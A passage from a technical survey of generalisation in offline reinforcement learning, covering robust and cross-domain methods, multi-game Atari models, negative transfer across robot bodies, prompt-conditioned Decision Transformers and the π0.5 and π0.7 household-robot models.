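Malik and colleagues prove that generalisation can be intractable once the differences between environments are around 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This holds even under their Weak Proximity condition, which requires the environments to have similar rewards and dynamics and to share a policy that is nearly optimal from the starting state in each. It also holds when the learner can query any action in any state and can solve each environment efficiently on its own. For some families of environments, finding a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best linear policy's takes a number of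 queries that grows as the smaller of A^H and 2^d, where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With four actions and ten steps, A^H is about a million.

In the proof, the shared policy is hidden among the A^H paths through a tree. Solving a single environment is easy, but the solution may work only there. The result holds whether the environments differ only in their rewards or only in their dynamics.

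Generalisation becomes tractable if the environments have identical, deterministic dynamics and satisfy Strong Proximity, which requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. The learner can then build its policy one step at a time by trying every action in many environments, estimating the best return available afterwards, and keeping the action with the highest average estimate.

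Without Strong Proximity, this procedure can choose the worse move. Suppose there are ten environments, and going right leads to a route that earns 1 in all of them. Going left leads to ten routes, each of which earns 1 in a different environment and 0 in the rest. The best return available after either move is 1 in every environment, so the procedure may choose left, where a single memoryless policy would average only 0.1.

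The positive result requires all environments to have identical dynamics, so it does not cover changes in dynamics. It also requires many environments. For ten steps, four actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 74,000 environments for each step. Malik and colleagues describe the result's applicability as limited.

The negative result is about how hard it is to find the shared policy. If the person who recorded a dataset already knew that policy and followed it, behaviour cloning would be enough, and the dataset could avoid this difficulty.

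### Preparing for the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning relies on a bound on the change. The user chooses a set U of possible dynamics, and the method looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

π_robust = the policy π that maximises min J(π,T) over all T in U,

where J(π,T) is the return of π under dynamics T. The set usually contains all dynamics within some distance of the recorded ones.

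For the 20 kg robot, suppose U allows any success rate on the ramp between a lower limit and 1, and requires the level route to be open. The last three columns show the robot's reward under different real conditions.

| Lower limit | Choice | Worst case in U | Ramp works 90% of the time | Ramp works 20% of the time | Ramp works 90% of the time, level route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Ramp | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
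| 0.5 | Level route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The robot loses 0.3 by using the wider set if the ramp works 90% of the time, and 0.4 by using the narrower set if the ramp works 20% of the time, a rate outside the narrower set. Widening the range for the ramp does not protect the robot if the level route is blocked, and here it makes the result worse.

The choice of distance also determines which changes the set can contain. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, 2026) tightens the bounds on how much data robust learning needs when the distance is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions. As usually defined for robust learning, the divergence is infinite if the new dynamics allow an outcome that had zero probability under the original dynamics. The set can therefore include dynamics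 in which a known failure is more frequent, but if the ramp never failed in the original dynamics, the set contains no failures however large it is. The bounds assume a simulator that the learner can query in any state, which an offline learner lacks.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outcomes move. A set based on it can include next states that never occurred, provided they are close to ones that did.

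Robust methods can also be more cautious than the objective requires. The robust version of the Q-learning update,

Q(s,a) = r + γ min E[max Q(s′,a′)], with the minimum over T in U,

chooses the worst dynamics separately for each state and action. Suppose the wind blows either north or south all day, and each leg of a round trip always succeeds with the wind but only half the time against it. The whole trip then succeeds half the time in either wind. The update assumes a headwind on both legs and puts the chance at a quarter.

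In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply robust learning to a large dataset from a source environment and a smaller one from the target environment, where the agent will work. They first showed that policies trained on both in the ordinary way are fragile. When they changed the joint movement of a simulated one-legged robot at test time, its score fell by 40.9% for a medium change and 72.4% for a hard one. The drops were larger when the policy had trained on only a tenth of the target data.

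The DROCO method makes cautious value estimates only for the source recordings. For each one, it uses the lowest value among states near the recorded next state. If the recorded state is worth 0.9 and its neighbours between 0.7 and 0.9, DROCO uses 0.7. The learned values are never too high if the neighbourhood includes every next state that could occur in the target.

But they can be too low by up to 2γεK/(1 − γ), where ε is the radius of the neighbourhood and K is how fast values change with distance. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and K = 1, this bound is 1.8, more than the robot with the ramp can earn in an episode. In practice, DROCO therefore replaces the neighbourhood with the predictions of several models trained on the target data.

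### What a few recordings from the target are worth

DROCO uses target data, so it is outside the strict zero-shot setting. The same is true of the other methods for off-dynamics reinforcement learning, in which the learner has plenty of source data and a little target data, and the two environments differ only in their dynamics. Their results show how much a small sample of target data helps, but do not show how well an agent copes with dynamics it has no data on.

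In the deterministic ramp example, a single recorded climb at 20 kg would eliminate the loss of 0.24, but a thousand recordings of the level route at that weight would not reduce it.

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *DARA*, correct the rewards in the source data. The method replaces each source reward r with

r − η log [T_source(s′|s,a) / T_target(s′|s,a)],

where η sets the strength of the correction. This lowers the reward for transitions that are more likely in the source than in the target. To estimate the ratio, DARA trains two classifiers to distinguish source recordings from target ones. One receives the state, action and next state, and the other only the state and action.

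Suppose the source data contain 1,000 climbs, of which 900 succeeded, and the target data contain 100, of which 30 succeeded. Source recordings outnumber target ones by 30 to 1 among successes and by 10 to 1 among all climbs. Dividing 30 by 10 gives 3, the ratio of the success rates, so the reward for a success falls by η log 3, or 1.10η. The reward for a failure rises by η log 7, or 1.95η.

The average corrected reward for a source climb is then 0.9 − 0.79η. With η = 1, it is 0.11, and the learner correctly prefers the level route, which is worth 0.6. With η = 0.1, it is 0.82, and the learner still climbs, although a climb in the target is worth only 0.3. The strength η matters because the correction penalizes mismatch and does not estimate the target value.

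Liu and colleagues tested DARA with six offline algorithms on two simulated robots whose body mass differed between source and target. The table averages their scores over both robots and four kinds of recording. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to an expert.

| Algorithm | All target data | 10% of target data | 10% plus source data | 10% plus corrected source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
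| BCQ | 42.5 | 23.6 | 33.0 | 36.8 |
| CQL | 55.0 | 27.7 | 32.2 | 44.2 |
| Average of all six | 36.1 | 14.5 | 19.9 | 25.0 |

Removing 90% of the target data lowers the score by 21.6 points on average. Adding source data recovers about a quarter of that loss, and correcting the rewards recovers about another quarter. Even with the correction, ten times as much source data did not make up for the missing target data in these tests.

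DARA can also use target recordings without rewards, since its classifiers don't need rewards. In tests with stairs, a real four-legged robot walked 22% to 59% further using policies trained with the correction than using policies trained on the unmodified source data.

### Choosing which source data to keep

Other methods discard source transitions that do not fit the target. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) argues that matching the dynamics is not enough, since a recording of a robot standing still may match the target perfectly and teach the agent nothing. Its method therefore also considers the value of each transition. *RIFT* (2026) examines whether an agent can learn from source data how better behaviour differs from worse, instead of reusing the transitions themselves. The source may also be a mixture. In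 *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four environments with different dynamics each supply a quarter of the source data.

Researchers used to test such methods on environments they built themselves. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common benchmark that multiplies friction or gravity by factors from 0.1 to 5, restricts joints, resizes limbs and rearranges mazes. Its offline target datasets contain only 5,000 transitions, or 10,000 for mazes, because with much more target data an ordinary offline method might not need data from the source environment.

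No method was best throughout the benchmark, and an ordinary algorithm trained on the pooled data often did well. Better source data did not reliably improve performance in the target environment, and performance in the source environment predicted it poorly. In the main experiments, however, the agents could act in at least one of the two environments, so some of these findings may not apply to purely offline learning.

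Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested that case, using a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions in the locomotion tasks. Their method, LoDADA, is based on the idea that two environments may have the same dynamics in some regions and different dynamics in others, as when a maze gains one wall.

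1. It groups the target transitions by next state, usually into 30 or 50 clusters.
2. It assigns each source transition to the nearest cluster and discards those too far from any.
3. In each cluster, a classifier learns to distinguish source from target data, which gives an estimate of how much the dynamics differ there.
4. It keeps 90% of the source transitions in the clusters with the smallest differences, 80% in the middle group and 70% in the rest.
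5. It trains IQL on the result, giving less weight to source transitions that fit poorly and keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the target data.

The table shows average scores per task. OTDF is an earlier filter that compares individual transitions.

| Method | Gravity or friction (32 tasks) | Body shape (16) | Maze layout (12) | Robot hand (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL on pooled data | 28.0 | 22.9 | 63.6 | 39.2 |
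| DARA | 27.7 | 23.9 | 48.0 | 37.7 |
| OTDF | 31.5 | 28.2 | 59.6 | 41.3 |
| LoDADA | 37.7 | 37.4 | 67.9 | 50.3 |

LoDADA has the highest average in every column, while DARA does no better than simple pooling in three of the four. But at five times normal gravity, no method reached 10 points on the one-legged or the two-legged robot.

The comparison may favour LoDADA somewhat, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the strength of the pull towards target behaviour separately for different tasks. On one robot-hand task, the score was 33.1 with 50 clusters and 23.9 with 30, and a user with only recordings would have no easy way to choose between these settings. The local classifiers may also matter less than the method's name suggests. Replacing them with a simple distance filter lowered the average over eight tasks from 39.6 to 37.3, and one task accounted for about two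 thirds of the difference.

Xia and colleagues also varied the target data on those eight tasks, which involve friction for one robot and gravity for another. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent.

| Target data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 5,000 expert transitions | 41.1 |
| 5,000 medium | 39.6 |
| 2,500 medium | 36.7 |
| 1,000 medium | 33.0 |
| 500 medium | 29.7 |
| 5,000 random and medium | 28.3 |
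| 5,000 random | 20.0 |

With LoDADA, 500 target transitions from a fairly competent agent produced a better policy than 5,000 from random actions. If the target data served only to reveal the dynamics, random actions might do nearly as well. The data seem to help largely by showing how to behave in the target environment, although this is partly because LoDADA pulls the policy towards whatever the target data contain. The experiment has no result for a policy trained on source data alone, so it does not show how much the first 500 transitions add.

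## One model trained on many games or robots

Tests with altered gravity or friction usually involve one robot and variations of it. Other datasets mix tasks that have much less in common, such as dozens of video games with different rules, or robots with two, four and six legs. Training on such a mixture might produce

- a policy that works at once, so that the model can act in a new environment without further training;
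- features that make later training cheaper, so that the model learns a new task from less data than an untrained one would need.

Researchers often use "generalisation" to mean either that a policy works immediately in a new environment or that its learned features help with training on a new task. The first claim needs a comparison with the same model trained on a single task and run in the same new environment, while the control for the second is the same model trained from scratch on the new task's data.

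Suppose a pretrained network scores 0 on a new game, and 60 after fine-tuning on a small dataset. The same network without pretraining scores 40 after training on that dataset, and a different algorithm scores 10. Pretraining therefore adds 20 points, and comparing with the other algorithm instead would overstate the gain as 50. Neither figure is evidence of zero-shot transfer, because the pretrained network scored 0 before fine-tuning.

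### Two early Atari generalists

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one Decision Transformer with 200 million parameters on recordings of 41 Atari games. The data, about 4.1 billion steps, came from the training runs of agents that had each learned a single game, and most of it was not expert play.

An ordinary Decision Transformer needs a user to request a return, but a good return in one game may be impossible in another. Lee and colleagues' model instead predicts the probability of each possible return R, multiplies it by

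exp(κ(R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)), with κ = 10,

and samples its target from the result. Suppose returns range from −20 to 100, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a return of 20, 0.1 to a return of 80 and one in a million to a return of 100. After the reweighting, it aims for 80 about 94% of the time and almost never for 100. The target is therefore high but still plausible.

The model's interquartile mean score on its training games was 126, compared with 101 for the data, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. Models that specialised in one game still did better.

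Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on five held-out games, using 1% of the recordings of each. It did better on these games than CQL trained from scratch. But CQL is a different algorithm with a different network, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of pretraining. Lee and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear" whether such models could adapt zero-shot.

In earlier experiments, larger CQL networks did no better than small ones, which suggested that value learning could not benefit from scale. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, showed that this was largely due to the network design. They made three changes to the CQL setup and trained it on 40 Atari games.

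- **Larger residual networks.** These image-recognition networks (ResNets) have shortcuts that let information skip layers. Kumar and colleagues added learned weights for each position on the screen. Performance rose with the size of these networks, whereas it fell with the size of the older design.
- **A classification loss for values.** As in Hidaoui and colleagues' experiments, the network predicts a distribution over 51 bins instead of a single value.
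- **Feature normalisation.** The network rescales its list of features for each screen to length 1, so the features cannot grow without limit during training.

The table shows the median score across games with the largest network in each test, on the same human-based scale.

| Component | Games | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights for screen positions | 40 | 54.9 | 98.9 |
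| Classification loss | 40 | 59.5 | 98.9 |
| Feature normalisation | 6 | 80.4 | 98.0 |
| CQL's pessimism | 40 | 11.1 | 98.9 |

The classification loss improved results by 39 points in the larger of two networks and by 12 in the smaller. Without pessimism, the agent did worse than random in many of the 40 games, although in a six-game test with a smaller network its interquartile mean fell by only about a sixth. This is a reason to be cautious about relaxing pessimism when the data are diverse.

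Value learning had its clearest advantage with poor data. When the recordings came from only the first fifth of each agent's training and averaged 51, Kumar and colleagues' value-learning model scored 77.8 and the Decision Transformer 30.6. With recordings of the whole training run, the scores were 114.1 and 111.8. Results varied widely between games. With the poor data, the value-learning model beat the human score in 17 of the 40 games, but in Zaxxon it earned 1.4 points and the human 9,173. Both research groups trained their main models only once because of the cost.

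All these scores are for training games. The network has a separate output layer for each game, so it can't estimate values for a game without one. To test the five held-out games, Kumar and colleagues kept the part of the network that processes images, replaced the later layers and trained on 1% of each game's recordings. The pretrained network scored 45% more than an identical network trained from scratch, which is the right comparison for measuring how much the pretrained features help.

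Pretraining also helped when the agents could practise in new variants of three training games, such as a version of Breakout with mostly invisible bricks. But none of the pretrained networks worked well with this kind of practice in Space Invaders, which was not among the training games. The researchers suspect that offline training had not taught the agents how to explore.

### When other tasks make a model worse

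Negative transfer means a model does worse on a task after training on a mixture than after training on that task alone. Abe, Osa and colleagues measured it on 16 simulated walking robots, with a million recorded steps for each, in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026). In one of their datasets, 70% of the steps came from the early, unskilled phase of each robot's training. The table shows IQL's returns on that dataset for some of the robots.

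| Robot | Legs | Trained alone | Trained on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 14.5 | 40.1 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Nao | 2 | 91.6 | 86.4 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 16 | | 39.4 | 37.6 |

The average does not show that some four-legged robots benefited greatly from pooling while returns collapsed for two of the bipeds. With expert data, pooling changed no robot's return by more than 1.5.

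Abe and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflicting gradients. Each task's gradient determines how the network's weights should change to reduce that task's loss. Suppose two tasks share two weights, and one task's gradient would change them by (1, 0.2) and the other's by (−1, 0.2). The average change is (0, 0.2), so the first weight, which matters most to both tasks, does not move. The usual measure of conflict is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is −0.92 here. Negative cosines became more common as the share of unskilled data and the number of different robots increased.

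The link between gradient conflict and harm from pooling is less certain than they suggest. They report a correlation of 0.815 between a robot's gain from pooling and how well its gradients agree with those of the other robots, but only for the six robots whose return changed by more than 10. Over all 16 robots, their published figures give a correlation of about 0.28. ANYmal B's gradients agreed least with those of the other robots, yet it lost almost nothing from pooling.

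Unequal reward scales can also cause negative transfer. A classification loss limits the influence of tasks with large rewards because the gradient for each bin's score, the predicted probability minus the target probability, always lies between −1 and 1. The tasks still need a common range of values. Kumar and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and 1, while *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) divided each task's rewards by the highest return achieved in it so far.

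Finally, tasks with more data can crowd out those with less, as in Hansen and Wang's dataset. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by first choosing games at random and then taking four transitions from each. But giving each task an equal share may not be enough. Abe and colleagues' robots all contributed the same amount of data, but nine of the 16 have four legs, so bipeds had fewer similar robots to learn from. This imbalance explains only part of the pattern, since the two-legged Nao lost little.

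### Reducing the interference

Abe and colleagues describe each robot as a graph of its joints and feet, group robots with similar graphs, and update the policy separately for each group. All robots still share one policy network and one value network. On the two datasets with 70% unskilled data, grouping raised IQL's average return by 34%, compared with 7% for PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient.

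On one of these datasets, ordinary pooling scored 37.6 and grouping scored 52.0. Grouping also makes more updates, each on fewer examples. When Abe and colleagues gave ordinary pooling the same number of updates and the same amount of data, it scored 44.2, so nearly half of the gain came from the update schedule. The choice of groups also mattered. Random groups scored 38.7, and groups based mostly on the number of legs scored 34.5. With good groups, pooling did clearly better on average than training each robot alone, which scored 39.4.

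Another remedy is a larger network. Nauman and colleagues found that gradients conflicted less often as networks grew, and that large value networks accounted for about 60% of their method's improvement over its starting point. They also replaced separate output layers with task embeddings, short lists of numbers that the network learns for each task and receives as input. This worked better at every network size they tried.

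Embeddings also help with new tasks, because an agent can try one it learned for an old task. Nauman and colleagues trained a simulated hand to manipulate 85 shapes, then tested it on 29 new ones without changing the network's weights. A randomly chosen old embedding gave satisfactory zero-shot results. Using 300 transitions from the new task to pick the best old embedding raised the success rate above 90%, though this result is not zero-shot.

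These agents learned online, by acting in their environments. On a benchmark of 80 tasks with 12 kinds of robot body, the online version of the method performed nearly 20% better than the offline version, even though the offline data came from experts. Larger networks and a better loss therefore do not remove all the difficulties of learning from recorded data.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether pooled data help with a new robot. They trained a model without one robot's data, then fine-tuned it on that robot's recordings. For each of the three robots they tested, the model learned faster than it did from scratch. This is evidence that the model learned useful features from the other robots, but it does not show that the policy would work on a new robot without fine-tuning.

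### Demonstrations as prompts

A transformer can also receive information about its task as a prompt. Prompt-DT, a version of the Decision Transformer, puts a short piece of a demonstration before the agent's recent history. This piece identifies the task, so the model needs no task number.

*DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) learns how long the prompt should be for each task. At every step, it retrieves the segment of a recorded high-return episode that is most similar to the current situation. It also trains a value function to correct the requested return when the original target is out of reach or too low.

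The method was tested on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks in which a simulated arm handles objects such as doors, drawers and coffee machines. HarmoDT, another method in the table, uses only part of the network for each task to reduce conflicts between the tasks' gradients. The table shows success rates on the 50 training tasks.

| Method | Better data | Poorer data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with task numbers | 60.4% | 34.5% |
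| IQL with task numbers | 56.2% | 43.3% |
| Prompt-DT | 71.6% | 51.4% |
| HarmoDT (best version) | 78.8% | 57.5% |
| DaCe-DT | 88.4% | 64.0% |

The researchers also report "zero-shot" results on unseen tasks with simulated animals. On one set of tasks, where a four-legged "ant" has to run in a given direction, DaCe-DT scored 356, Prompt-DT 279, and a transformer with task embeddings instead of demonstrations 165. However, DaCe-DT retrieves its prompts from expert segments of the unseen task, so its results are not zero-shot transfer by Kirk and colleagues' definition, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

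A demonstration can show an agent most of what it needs to do. In a T-maze with its exit on the left, an agent that has seen an expert turn left can score 0.81 by copying the turn, even if it has learned nothing from other mazes. The comparison between DaCe-DT and Prompt-DT is reasonable because both receive demonstrations. Measuring how much the training mixture contributes would require another control, a model trained from scratch on the same expert segments.

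Written task descriptions reveal less about how to act than recorded trajectories do. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) combines the two to help a model infer its task. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses descriptions as prompts and to generate extra training trajectories, but its goal is a single policy for a fixed set of tasks, not new ones.

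### Robots in homes they have never seen

The strongest evidence that a policy can work immediately in an unseen environment comes from real robots, mostly trained by imitation. Physical Intelligence, a US company, builds vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. The company starts with a model already trained on images and text, then trains it on robot recordings.

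The company's π0.5 model learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes. Its training also included data from stationary arms in other homes and various robots in laboratories, as well as images with text from the web. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the model put away dishes, laundry and other items in three real homes that had contributed no data. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. The model still made mistakes, for instance with unfamiliar drawer handles.

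In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of locations in the mobile robots' data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training examples the same. Performance in unseen mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, as it had with the number of Procgen levels. With 104 locations, the model performed about as well as a control model whose training data included the test homes. Adding recordings from the test homes would therefore probably have helped little on these tasks.

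This success depended on data from the other robots. A model trained only on the mobile robots' data from the 104 locations did much worse, and so did one trained only on data from the test homes. Removing either the stationary arms or the laboratory robots from the full mixture also lowered performance significantly.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a later model, *π0.7*, on failures and recordings of earlier models as well as good demonstrations. They labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. Without these labels, a cloned policy would average good and bad behaviour. At test time, the user requests quality 5 and no mistakes, much as a Decision Transformer's user requests a high return.

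Some of the recordings used to train π0.7 come from a model trained by reinforcement learning. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes how that model learns a value function from demonstrations, uses it to mark actions that were better than expected, and then retrains on the robot's own experience of each task. π0.7 imitates the resulting behaviour, so it benefits from reinforcement learning without estimating values itself.

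Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training. It followed sequences of three to six instructions significantly better than the company's earlier models. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but π0.7 could follow an instruction to do the reverse more reliably than the earlier models.

The model also transferred a skill to a different body. It folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, matching expert human operators the first time they tried the task with those arms by remote control. The model had no recordings of these arms folding laundry, but it had recordings of them doing other things and of other robots folding laundry, so neither the body nor the task was entirely new. In another test, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person told it what to do at each step. This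 coaching gave the model information at test time, as a demonstration would.

When Ai and colleagues removed the quality labels or the recordings of earlier models, performance fell on every task they checked, especially in successes per hour. These tasks, such as making espresso and folding boxes, were familiar, so the experiment does not show whether data from reinforcement learning also help in a new kitchen.

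### The contribution of pretrained vision and language models

A model trained on millions of captioned images may recognise a colander even if no robot in its data has touched one. *π0.5* tests this by comparing models trained with and without web data. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to overall performance in the mock homes, while leaving out other robots' recordings did. But the model without web data did significantly worse on instructions that named unfamiliar kinds of object. It was also worse at choosing the next step of a long task.

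This suggests that the robot recordings provide most of the ability to carry out household tasks in a new home, while the web data help the robot understand which object to pick up and what to do next. General knowledge alone was not enough even for planning. Of all the planning methods tested, GPT-4, a large language model with no training on robot data, performed worst.

However, the comparison understates the contribution of pretraining, because both versions, with and without web data in the later training, start from a network already trained on images and text. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to train the same network on the same robot recordings from random starting weights.

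π0.7 relies even more on pretrained models. About 4 billion of its 5 billion parameters are in a network that started as Google's Gemma 3. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters, also pretrained on web data, produces images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These images helped the robot follow unusual instructions, such as picking up an object one would use to eat soup, so that part of the improvement comes from a model that learned largely outside robotics.

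Ai and colleagues concede that, with such broad training data, it is hard to tell how new an instruction is. For many users, good features may matter more than a policy that works immediately. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through a service that lets customers upload recordings and fine-tune the models before running them on their own robots.
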